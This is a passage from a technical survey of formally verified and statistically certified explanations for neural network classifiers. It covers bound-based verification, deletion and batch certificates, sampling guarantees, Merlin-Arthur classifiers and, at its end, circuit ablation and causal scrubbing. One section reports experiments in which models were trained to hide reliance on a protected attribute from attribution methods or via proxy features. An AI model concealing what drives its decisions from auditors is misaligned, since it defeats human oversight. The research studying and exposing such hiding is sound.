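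Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, treats each unit separately. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each unit is at most 2 and the margin is at least −1.5. Because this lower bound is negative, it does not show whether the margin can fall below zero. The bound is too pessimistic because $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and $h_2$ only when $x_2 = -1$, so they cannot both reach 2 at once.

Methods in the CROWN family bound each unit by a straight line in the inputs, which preserves such connections. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

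$$\max(0, z) \;\leq\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

Here this gives $h_1 \leq (x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$ and $h_2 \leq (x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x_2$ and gives $h_1 + h_2 \leq x_1 + 2 \leq 3$, so the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is closer, but it is still negative, so it does not prove that the class stays the same. In fact the sum never exceeds 2, so the margin is always at least 0.5 and the class cannot change.

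Such bounds are sound, because a positive lower bound on the margin proves that the class stays the same. They are also incomplete, because a negative bound doesn't show whether the class can change. A verifier can resolve this by branch and bound, which splits the problem by whether a unit is on or off. If $x_1 + x_2 < 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and the margin is at least 0.5. If $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$, the bound is still −0.5, so the verifier also splits on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. The sum is then either $2x_1$ or $x_1 + x_2$, and neither exceeds 2. Three cases are enough here, but the number can double with every undecided unit, so practical verifiers have a time limit.

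### Freeing one input at a time

The simplest way to find an explanation is deletion, which here starts with every feature fixed and frees each one that the verifier proves safe. With linear bounds alone, the two-neuron network gives:

| Features free | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.5 | feature 1 stays free |
| {1,2} | −0.5 | feature 2 returns to its fixed value |

The explanation is {2}, which is sufficient but not minimal, because no feature needs to be fixed. An explanation found with an incomplete verifier can include unnecessary features, but it is still sufficient.

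De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, timed deletion on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They compared it with binary search, which tries to free large batches of features and halves a batch when the proof fails, and with their own program, FaVeX. All three used the same verifier, which combines bounds with branching. The table gives means over 100 images:

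| ReLU units | Images | Radius | Features in explanation | One by one (s) | Binary search (s) | FaVeX (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 | GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 | MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 | GTSRB | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

The three methods process the features in the same order, so the explanations have the same size. FaVeX uses binary search until it finds a single feature that it can't free, then continues one feature at a time. When it frees another feature, it also reuses the previous search by starting from the input that came closest to changing the class and varying only the new feature. On GTSRB with 100 units, this shortcut alone cut the mean time from 275 to 55 seconds.

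### Proofs on a smaller network

Each query can also become easier if the network is smaller. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, replace some neurons with the ranges of values they can take, so the reduced network outputs a range for each class score. If class $c$ stays ahead even in the worst case within those ranges, it also stays ahead in the original network. To decide whether feature $i$ can vary, the program:

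1. reduces the network and asks the verifier whether the class is safe with feature $i$ free;
2. frees the feature if the answer is yes;
3. otherwise runs the original network on the counterexample, and keeps the feature fixed if the class really changes;
4. restores some neurons if the class doesn't change, and asks again.

In the two-neuron network with feature 2 fixed, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. Replacing it with that range leaves one neuron, and the margin is at least $2.5 - 1 - 1 = 0.5$, so feature 1 can vary. With both features free, $h_2$ can reach 2, and the reduced network allows a margin of −1.5 at the input (1,1). But the original network's margin there is 0.5, so the counterexample is false and the program restores the second neuron. A complete verifier then proves that feature 2 can vary too.

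The experiments began with 10% of the neurons and added another 10% at each refinement. The MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the other two were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The comparison was ordinary deletion on the full network:

| Images | Radius | Mean time, full network | Mean time, with reduction | Pixels fixed at the time limit, full network | Pixels fixed at the time limit, with reduction |
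|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 31 min | 20 min | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 6.5 h | 2.8 h | 502 | 231 |

The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. Given enough time and a verifier that always returns an answer, both procedures end with the same set, so the explanations were shorter only because the reduced networks let the program get further before the limit.

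Two heuristic methods that rely on sampling, Anchor and SIS, were much less reliable. Anchor's explanations were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images, and SIS's for 22%, 6% and 0%. Anchor, which aims only for approximate sufficiency, usually took about a second or less.

The order of deletion also affects the size of the explanation. In a separate MNIST test, Bassan and colleagues got explanations of 153 pixels on average when they started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive. Ordering pixels by their Shapley values gave 176, and going through the image in its stored order gave 231.

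### Inputs the verifier could not settle

On larger networks, many verifier queries end without an answer. Ordinary deletion then keeps the feature fixed, as if it mattered. De Palma and colleagues separate these unsettled features from those for which the verifier found a counterexample, an input with another class. Their procedure also leaves unsettled features free in later queries, which enlarges the box of allowed inputs and makes counterexamples easier to find.

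They tested this on two convolutional networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The smaller had about 24,600 ReLU units and the larger about 230,000. The figures are means over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one:

| ReLU units | Images | Radius | Ordinary deletion: fixed features | Time | Three-way: with counterexample | Three-way: unsettled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
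| 24,600 | MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 h | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 4.0 h | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 h | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

Ordinary deletion found no counterexamples on these networks, so it did not show that any of the features it fixed mattered. The three-way explanations were slightly longer in total but took 13% to 31% of the time ordinary deletion needed.

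If both groups in the explanation keep their present values, the class can't change within the radius. However, a counterexample in the three-way procedure is weaker evidence about a feature than one in ordinary deletion. In ordinary deletion, the verifier has already proved that the class can't change while the new feature is fixed, so any counterexample must change that feature. In the three-way procedure, the unsettled features are also free and might be able to change the class by themselves.

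In the paper's nine-feature example, the ordinary run proves that feature 8 can vary together with features 1 to 5. In the three-way run, feature 7 is unsettled and therefore left free. The verifier then finds a counterexample when it frees feature 8, so feature 8 joins the explanation. But this run proves only features 1 to 5 safe, and the ordinary run showed that feature 8 could have joined them. The example therefore violates the paper's own definition, which requires that the verifier can add no further feature to the safe group. I'd treat the group with counterexamples as a useful indication of where the class is fragile, not as a list of features proven necessary.

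### Freeing many inputs at once

Deletion needs many queries because features that are each safe to vary alone may not be safe to vary together, as in the example with two protected attributes. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the linear bound itself, not just the verifier's result.

For each rival class $k$, let $b_k$ be the value of the linear bound on $f_k - f_c$ at the instance, and let $c_{k,j}$ be the most that feature $j$ can add to this bound within its allowed range. A whole set $A$ can vary safely if

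$$b_k + \sum_{j \in A} c_{k,j} \leq 0 \quad \text{for every } k \neq c.$$

This condition is the batch certificate. Each rival class has a budget of $-b_k$, and every free feature uses up part of it. In the two-neuron network, the rival's lead is at most $x_1 - 0.5$, so the budget is 0.5. Freeing feature 1 would use 1, and freeing feature 2 uses 0, so only feature 2 can be freed and the explanation is {1}. Deletion with the same kind of bounds gave {2}.

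Finding the largest set of features that stays within the limits is a knapsack problem with one limit per rival class. At each step, FAME greedily picks the feature whose largest share of any limit is smallest. In a single round, its explanations were on average fewer than nine features longer than those from an exact MILP solver, and it ran about nine to twelve times faster.

Loose bounds can leave no budget. FAME therefore also computes bounds for smaller domains in which at most $m$ features change at once, and certifies batches of at most $m$ features. If only one feature of the two-neuron network can change, both sums stay between −1 and 1, and the bound on the rival's lead drops from $x_1 - 0.5$ to $x_1 - 1.5$. After freeing a batch, FAME recomputes the bounds and looks for another. When it finds no more batches, it tests the remaining features individually.

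The comparison was VeriX+, an earlier program that uses binary search and an exact verifier. One can also run VeriX+ after FAME to remove features that FAME's bounds couldn't free:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
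| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

The radii were 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. FAME's explanations were larger on the fully connected GTSRB network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The networks are tiny, with 20 hidden units in the fully connected ones.

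A harder test, with a radius of 2/255, used ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, in which shortcuts carry values past some of the layers. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. One round of batch certificates freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports only 241 freed pixels for the full pipeline, which adds the individual tests. Those tests should only increase the total, and the paper doesn't explain why it is lower. By either figure, more than half of the pixels had to stay fixed.

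### Networks built to be easier to explain

The batch certificate works because a linear bound is a sum of separate contributions. A neural additive model is also such a sum by design. In the basic version, each of its small networks takes a single feature, so a verifier can compute the most that each feature can reduce the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 and four features can reduce it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4. Freeing the first two can reduce the margin by at most 3, but freeing the third as well could reduce it by 6, so the last two features form a smallest sufficient set. The number of verification queries grows linearly with the size of the problem.

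But such a model can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* studies models that also include small networks for groups of features. Even if the group size is capped at a constant, finding a smallest sufficient set is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for neural networks in general. Under standard assumptions, finding one takes more than a polynomial number of verification queries in the worst case.

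The paper offers two ways around this. The first is the cautious test described earlier, in which the free features can take different values in each small network. The worst-case losses then add up again, and a MILP solver can find the smallest set that passes the test. The second requires sparse interactions. It merges networks that share features, directly or through a chain of others, until no feature belongs to more than one group. The losses of different groups are then independent, and if the groups are small, the method finds a truly smallest sufficient set for the original model.

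The researchers compared both methods with two versions of deletion that differed only in feature order, using models with pairwise interactions on nine tabular datasets and a radius of 0.1. The cautious test was faster on eight datasets but gave the shortest explanations on only four. The sparse method gave the shortest explanations on all nine and was fastest on seven. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, it fixed 21% of the features in 12 minutes on average, while the two deletion methods fixed 55% and 62% in 50 and 54 minutes. Several mean times for deletion are close to 3,600 seconds, which suggests a one-hour limit. If so, part of the difference in explanation size comes from unfinished runs.

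More complex interactions improve accuracy but reduce this advantage. On a bike-rental dataset, accuracy rose from 0.916 with groups of two features to 0.930 with groups of four. The sparse method solved every instance with groups of two and three but had much more trouble finishing with groups of four.

### Regions instead of lists of features

A list of fixed features is a rather rigid explanation because it requires some features to keep their exact values and lets all the others vary by the same amount. Labbaf and colleagues (2025) instead use Craig interpolants, which describe a region of inputs that the network assigns to the same class.

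If two statements $P$ and $Q$ contradict each other, Craig's interpolation theorem guarantees a third statement $I$ that follows from $P$, contradicts $Q$, and mentions only what $P$ and $Q$ have in common. To explain why a network gives the instance $v$ the class $c$, $P$ states that the input is $v$, and $Q$ states that the network gives the input a class other than $c$. These statements have only the input features in common, so $I$ is a condition on those features. The instance satisfies $I$ because $I$ follows from $P$, and every input that satisfies $I$ has class $c$ because $I$ contradicts $Q$. $I$ is therefore a sufficient explanation in the form of a region, and a solver can derive it from its proof that $P$ and $Q$ contradict each other.

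For the two-neuron network and the instance (0,0), one interpolant is

$$x_1 + x_2 \leq 1 \quad \text{and} \quad x_1 - x_2 \leq 1.$$

Under these conditions each unit is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The region extends without limit as $x_1$ falls and includes (−100, 50). Within it, $x_2$ can vary more when $x_1$ is lower, which no list of fixed features can express. However, the explanation is harder to read, especially with hundreds of features. A prediction also has many interpolants, and a different proof may give a different region.

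### How the radius changes the answer

Every feature list in this section depends on the radius. In the two-neuron network, an exact verifier gives three different answers for the same instance:

| Radius | Minimal sufficient set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.25 | none | $h_1 + h_2$ is at most twice the radius |
| from 1.25 to just below 2.5 | {1} | with $x_1 = 0$, the sum is at most the radius |
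| 2.5 or more | {1,2} | changing either feature alone can change the class |

Every feature looks irrelevant when the radius is very small, and every feature has to be fixed when it is very large. Neither result is very informative about what distinguishes this input from others.

On real images, the answer can change quickly. Bassan and colleagues varied the radius for their MNIST network and measured the average explanation:

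| Radius | Pixels in explanation | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59 | 53 |
| 0.008 | 88 | 63 |
| 0.009 | 119 | 82 |
| 0.010 | 153 | 95 |
| 0.011 | 187 | 102 |
| 0.012 | 219 | 110 |

As the radius grows from about 1.8 to 3.1 grey levels on a 255-level scale, the explanation becomes nearly four times as long. A larger radius allows more real counterexamples and also loosens the verifier's bounds. In the two-neuron network, linear bounds can't show that both features are free once the radius reaches 5/6, although both are in fact free up to 1.25. The average explanation size therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

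Boumazouza and colleagues left out images whose class couldn't change within the radius, since nothing has to be fixed for them. The set of images therefore depends on the radius, which makes average sizes from different papers hard to compare even on the same dataset.

### The largest networks so far

De Palma and colleagues tested the largest network in these experiments, with about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. Although the network was trained to be robust and easy to verify, an explanation took more than an hour on average, and the verifier left about 250 features per image unsettled. The results cover only three images per dataset.

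GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, about ten thousand times as many, and some later models are larger. Architecture is also an obstacle. The experiments by De Palma and colleagues cover feedforward ReLU networks, and the researchers say that other architectures will first need better verification methods. Language models also contain attention layers, which multiply values that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU unit's output.

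Text raises a further problem because words don't vary continuously. The 2025 paper by Bassan and colleagues includes one small language test, on a classifier for medical safety. The explanations took about 0.7 seconds and contained 6.7 features on average. But the test allowed only small changes to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence, so the certificate covers nearby embeddings and doesn't identify which words the classifier needed.

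## Guarantees from samples and from an untrusted explainer

Verifiers need the network's weights. A customer who can only submit forms to a lender's website doesn't have them, and an auditor may have them but find the network too large to verify. Both can still run the model on inputs of their choice. From these runs they can estimate how often a claim fails, but they can't prove that it never does.

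### What a clean sample proves

A completion fills in the features that a set leaves free. A probabilistic sufficient set, or ε-error certificate, keeps the prediction the same for at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its completions.

To test a set, a program draws $n$ random completions and runs the model on each. If a share $p$ of all completions change the prediction, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

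$$(1-p)^n \leq e^{-pn}.$$

For $p = 3/n$, this probability is at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A set that fails on more than $3/n$ of its completions therefore passes the test less than 5% of the time. If all $n$ sampled completions pass, we can be 95% confident that the set fails on less than about $3/n$ of all its completions. With 10,000 samples, this limit is 0.03%.

If 100 yes-or-no features are free, there are $2^{100}$ completions, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. If 0.03% of them are counterexamples, that is still about $4 \times 10^{26}$ counterexamples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of free features, so the test needs no more samples for a large input than for a small one.

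A random sample also misses the inputs an applicant probably cares about most, those that differ only slightly from her own form. A random completion differs from her form in about 50 of the 100 free features. Only 100 completions differ in exactly one, and the chance that 10,000 draws include any of them is less than one in $10^{24}$. A set can therefore easily pass the test even though changing one of those features would reverse the decision. Checking all the single changes directly takes only 100 more runs.

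The 95% confidence applies to one test of one set. If a program tests 100 sets, each of which fails on $3/n$ of its completions, about five will pass by luck. For 95% confidence in all 100 results at once, the limit has to rise to about $7.6/n$. A program that keeps proposing sets until one passes should therefore test the final set on a fresh sample.

### Which completions to draw

The violating share depends on how likely each completion is. In the small model, suppose that 90% of real applicants with $x_3 = 0$ have both $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 1. The set {3}, as an explanation of (1,0,0), then fails for 90% of these applicants but only 25% of uniformly sampled completions. If no completion is more than $r$ times as likely in reality as in the sample, the real violating share is at most $r$ times the sampled one. But with 100 yes-or-no features, a uniform sampler gives each combination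 a probability of $2^{-100}$, so $r$ can be enormous.

*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by letting the user exclude impossible inputs. Their tool, CLIME, samples only inputs that satisfy a logical formula and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. For a bank's marketing data, the formula requires, for example, that students are unmarried and under 35. Adding such constraints replaced two of the five features CLIME listed as most important for one client.

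Drawing uniformly from the solutions of a formula can be slow, so CLIME can also use an almost uniform sampler. If the sampler's probabilities are within 10% of uniform, a limit of 0.03% becomes 0.033%. This correction covers only the sampler's error. Some possible applicants are still more common than others, so the user has to supply weights if the result is meant to describe real applicants.

### Finding a small set with few queries

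One also has to find a set worth testing, and an exact certificate can require exponentially many queries. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* avoids this by allowing a few exceptions and letting the search fail on some instances.

Its theorem covers models with yes-or-no features and assumes that every input is equally likely. Let $C(f)$ be the size of the smallest exact certificate, averaged over all inputs. For at least a share $1-\delta$ of instances, the algorithm finds an ε-error certificate whose size is at most a polynomial in $C(f)$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The number of queries is polynomial in those quantities and the number of features, but the limit on certificate size doesn't depend on the number of features.

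The algorithm relies on noise sensitivity, the chance that the output changes when each feature of a random input gets a new random value with some small probability. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, estimate how much fixing it would lower the noise sensitivity on average.
2. Add the feature with the largest reduction to the set, and hold it at the instance's value.
3. Repeat on the restricted model until the set reaches a chosen size.
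4. Test the set on random completions, and return nothing if too many of them change the prediction.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and ignores 98 others. Anchor, the rule-finding program, adds to its rule whichever feature makes the output most predictable. But fixing any single feature leaves the output at 1 half the time, so Anchor may add many of the 98 irrelevant features first. Noise sensitivity distinguishes the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. If each feature gets a new random value with probability 0.2, it flips with probability 0.1, and the output changes with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers the probability of an output change to 0.10, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 0.18.

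The chosen features trace one path through a decision tree that approximates the model. The whole tree could be far too large to build, but the algorithm needs only the path that the instance follows. A theorem by Clifford Smyth implies that a model whose certificates are small on average is close to a tree of limited depth, so the path is not too long.

The final test protects individual users, because an applicant whose instance is an exception will usually get no explanation and will only rarely get a wrong one.

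The size guarantee is weak in practice. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, object that for images of reasonable size it allows sets that cover the whole image. The proof supports this objection, since its exponents put the limit above $10^{50}$ features, ignoring constants, when $C(f) = 2$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$. The algorithm may well find much smaller sets, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

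### How far an explanation remains valid

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, start from an explanation that another method has already produced, such as a linear model from LIME that approximates the black-box model near the instance. Their program, Ecertify, looks for the largest box around the instance in which the explanation stays accurate enough. They measure accuracy by fidelity, which is 1 minus the gap between the explanation's output and the black-box model's.

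Suppose the model computes $x^2$ for one feature, the instance is 0, and the explanation is that the output is always 0. If fidelity must be at least 0.75, the explanation is valid up to a distance of 0.5. A search might go like this:

| Half-width tested | Distances sampled | Share of violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | none | accept |
| 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | three quarters | reject |
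| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | half | reject |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | none | accept |

Ecertify samples only the part of each box that it has not yet accepted. This saves queries, but an early mistake remains in every later box. If the model behaves differently on an interval of length 0.0001 inside the first box, 1,000 uniform queries miss that interval 88% of the time.

The simplest strategy is to sample uniformly. An adaptive strategy samples around several random centres, keeps the half of them with the lowest fidelity, and samples more around those. It finds violations sooner if fidelity falls gradually towards them, but an isolated pocket of violations has no such gradual fall to guide the search.

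For uniform sampling with $Q$ queries, the lowest sampled fidelity is within $\eta$ of the true minimum with probability at least $1 - e^{-QF}$, where $F$ is the share of the sampled region whose fidelity is within $\eta$ of that minimum. This is the clean-sample bound again, since $F = 3/Q$ gives 95%. But $F$ is unknown, and Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities, so the estimate also leaves out any low-fidelity pocket that the sample missed.

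In a synthetic test with ten features, the true half-width was 0.1. With ten queries per region, the adaptive strategy returned 0.142 on average, so at least some runs accepted boxes that contained violations. With 10,000 queries it returned 0.1, but a third strategy, which spreads its samples around a growing number of randomly chosen centres, returned 0.117. With 1,000 features and 10,000 queries, all three strategies came within about 10% of the true value in 14 seconds or less, while a general-purpose optimiser took almost five minutes.

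On real data, LIME's explanations usually had wider trust regions than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at the instance, while LIME is less accurate there but stays accurate further away. On a home-equity credit dataset, reusing LIME's explanations within their regions saved about 80% of the model queries. Dhurandhar and colleagues counted an applicant as covered if the top 60% of her features by importance lay inside the region, so some applicants counted as covered were outside the certified box. Explanations computed separately for inputs inside a region shared 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for inputs outside it.

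Knowing something about the model can replace some of the sampling. If the model's output changes by at most $l$ per unit of distance, and a linear explanation with slope $s$ matches it at the instance, the explanation is valid within a distance equal to the permitted gap divided by $s + l$. For $x^2$ between −1 and 1, $l$ is 2 and $s$ is 0, so a permitted gap of 0.25 guarantees a half-width of 0.125 without querying the model. This is a quarter of the true half-width, but the guarantee holds at every point within it.

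The paper also suggests certifying counterfactuals by taking a change that altered one applicant's class, applying it to other inputs, and checking whether their class changes too. It doesn't test this idea.

### A cooperative prover and an adversarial one

In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, a program called Merlin sees the whole input and selects a few features, and a second program, Arthur, predicts the class from those features alone. The name comes from a type of interactive proof in complexity theory. The classifier is a new model with its own explainer, so it can't explain a model that is already in use.

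High accuracy doesn't show that the selected features are informative. Suppose that every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin can select the sea in every boat picture and the sky in every island picture. If Arthur learns this convention, he classifies every picture correctly, although neither feature distinguishes the classes.

Wäldchen and colleagues therefore add a third program, Morgana, which selects features to make Arthur predict the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which program made the selection and may answer "Don't know!" Given a boat picture, Morgana can exploit the code by selecting the sky. Arthur's best defence is to reject both features, which forces Merlin to select a feature that occurs in only one class.

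This produces two error rates that a researcher can measure on test data:

- The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's selection.
- The soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is how often Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class.

Both are the worse of the two classes' rates. The theorem uses them to bound precision, the probability that another input with the same selected features has the same true class. Averaged over the inputs, Merlin's precision is at least

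$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + (\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s / B}.$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The relative success rate $\alpha$ is how often Morgana convinces Arthur of the wrong class divided by how often Merlin convinces it of the right one, both measured on inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully. The asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$ measures how much a group of features can be concentrated in a few inputs of one class while being spread over many inputs of the other.

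The paper's example has 14 pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures with a different fish in each, and one picture with six fruits. The second has six pictures with one of those fruits in each, and one picture with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so each has a precision of 1/2. But Merlin can use any fish to signal the first class and any fruit to signal the second, which fails only on the two pictures with six objects. Both error rates are therefore 1/7. With the correct value $\kappa = 6$, the theorem correctly guarantees a precision of at least 0.36. Assuming $\kappa = 1$ would give a bound of 0.71, which is higher than the actual precision of 1/2.

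The result is sensitive to both unknowns. With balanced classes and error rates of 5%, the guarantee is:

| $\kappa/\alpha$ | Precision is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

A feature unrelated to the class already has a precision of 0.5, so the guarantee in the last row is not useful. At a precision of 0.90, the selected features provide, on average, at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to determine the class.

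Wäldchen and colleagues can't confirm that a real dataset has a small $\kappa$. They prove that $\kappa$ is at most the number of possible selections per input, but that number is exponential for arbitrary sets of pixels. They conjecture that a harmful group of features would be hard for Merlin to find.

A second theorem doesn't require $\kappa$ or $\alpha$, but it assumes that Morgana is perfect. If Arthur's best strategy fails on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs against such a Morgana, then Merlin's features determine the class on some set containing the remaining $1-\epsilon$. In the fish example, this set consists of the 12 pictures with a single object. A perfect Morgana is feasible for small tables, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven features out of 14.

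Neither theorem guarantees that Merlin's selection is a sufficient set for the combined system. Another input may contain the same features, but Merlin also receives that input's other features and may select a different set, which can lead Arthur to a different class.

### Tests on census data and digits

The main experiment tested whether Merlin could hide discrimination. The researchers trained the system to accept only men, using census data and one selected feature per person, and penalised Merlin for selecting "sex". Without a soundness requirement, Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur continued to discriminate. With a required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin selected "sex" again. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from selecting it, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped as well.

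The researchers had removed marital status and relationship, two features closely related to sex. With both restored, the system hid "sex" and still reached 71%, mostly by using relationship. This is consistent with the theorem, because relationship is itself informative about sex. The method exposes a private code, but people still have to recognise proxies themselves.

For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks to hide the same feature from six common attribution methods. Each network was more than 98% accurate at identifying sex, yet none of the methods strongly highlighted the feature.

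They also compared the precision bound with direct estimates on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The bound was always below the estimate. It was close for large selections of pixels and much too low for very small ones. This supports the assumption that $\kappa$ and $1/\alpha$ are small, but only for two easy problems.

### From pixels to concepts

The original theory covers two classes, and its image experiments select raw pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to many classes and to concepts, such as the objects in a picture. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, converts each image into a list of concept values, and Merlin and Morgana select from that list. The paper reports better results than a pixel-based version on complex image datasets.

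The bound now applies to each class against all the others, but $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ remain unknown. Turan and colleagues say that neither can in general be estimated from data. They use the theory to motivate the design and do not measure the bound in their experiments. Estimating precision directly requires the same selected values to occur in several inputs, which rarely happens when concepts have continuous values. The guarantee also takes the concept values as given. If the first model marks a shadow as a dog, Arthur's errors may stay low while the explanation misleads its reader.

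### When the assumptions are wrong

| Method | Needs | Promises | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random completions | queries and a distribution | a violating share below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence | real inputs follow another distribution |
| Noise-sensitivity search | queries, yes-or-no features, uniform inputs | a set with few violations, for most instances | real inputs are not uniform, or the set is too large to be useful |
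| Trust region | queries, an explanation and a fidelity threshold | a box in which the explanation is probably accurate | the search misses a small pocket |
| Merlin-Arthur | labelled data, a newly trained classifier, limits on $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ | features that are informative about the class on average | Morgana is too weak, or $\kappa$ is large |

Testing on the wrong distribution can make a result look better or worse than it is. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, for Merlin-Arthur classifiers, the real error rates exceed the measured ones by at most the distance between the test distribution and the real one, plus a sampling error. With 1,000 test inputs per class, the sampling error alone is about 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

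A weak search, by contrast, always makes the result look better than it is. Suppose one selection out of 10,000 would fool Arthur, and Morgana tries 100 at random. This search succeeds about 1% of the time, so if Merlin always succeeds, $\alpha$ is about 0.01. (The paper inverts this ratio.) The measured soundness error is then about a hundredth of what a full search would find, and a user who assumes $\alpha = 1$ will mistake it for the true error.

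More computing power doesn't always solve this. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which Merlin's task is easy in one class, but in the other class Morgana has to find pixels that add up to a given total, which is an NP-hard problem. Arthur can then classify perfectly from features unrelated to the class, and a Morgana with realistic resources may never expose his reliance on them.

The paper proposes that auditors bring their own Morgana to test a commercial classifier. If this Morgana fools Arthur, the counterexample is valid whatever the values of $\kappa$ and $\alpha$. If it doesn't, the auditor needs some reason to believe this Morgana searches at least as well as the company's Merlin.

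## Testing explanations of a model's internals and stated reasons

A Merlin-Arthur classifier shows which features it used, so an auditor knows what to attack. A large language model doesn't show this, so researchers look inside it for the components that produce a behaviour, and users ask it for its reasons. Both approaches produce claims about what matters and what doesn't. An auditor can test such a claim by changing something that supposedly doesn't matter and checking whether the behaviour changes.

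### Circuits and ablation

A neural network is a graph of components, such as neurons, image filters or attention heads, that pass their outputs to later components. A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers have proposed a circuit that does this.

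The claim resembles a sufficient set, with components in place of features. The other components cannot simply be deleted, because later ones need some input from them. Ablation instead replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input.

The choice matters even in the small model. Suppose a network computes $h_1 = x_1$ AND $x_2$ and $h_2 = x_3$, and outputs $h_1$ OR $h_2$. Someone proposes that $h_2$ alone is the circuit, so we ablate $h_1$:

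| Replacement for $h_1$ | Share of inputs with the original output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7/8 |
| its value on a random input | 13/16 on average |
| the most harmful value for each input | 1/2 |

Setting $h_1$ to zero causes an error only on (1,1,0). Taking $h_1$ from a random input sets it to 1 a quarter of the time, which also causes errors on other inputs. In the worst case, the output is correct only on the four inputs with $x_3 = 1$. The average of $h_1$ is 1/4, a value it never takes in normal use, so the result of using it would depend on how the OR component handles that value.

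### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) turned ablation into a general test of explanations. An explanation here is a simple diagram of the computation, with each step mapped to a part of the network. Suppose component A is mapped to a step that checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. If the explanation is correct, A's output on a list that starts with 5 should be interchangeable with its output on a list that starts with 8, and the other numbers in the list shouldn't affect A.

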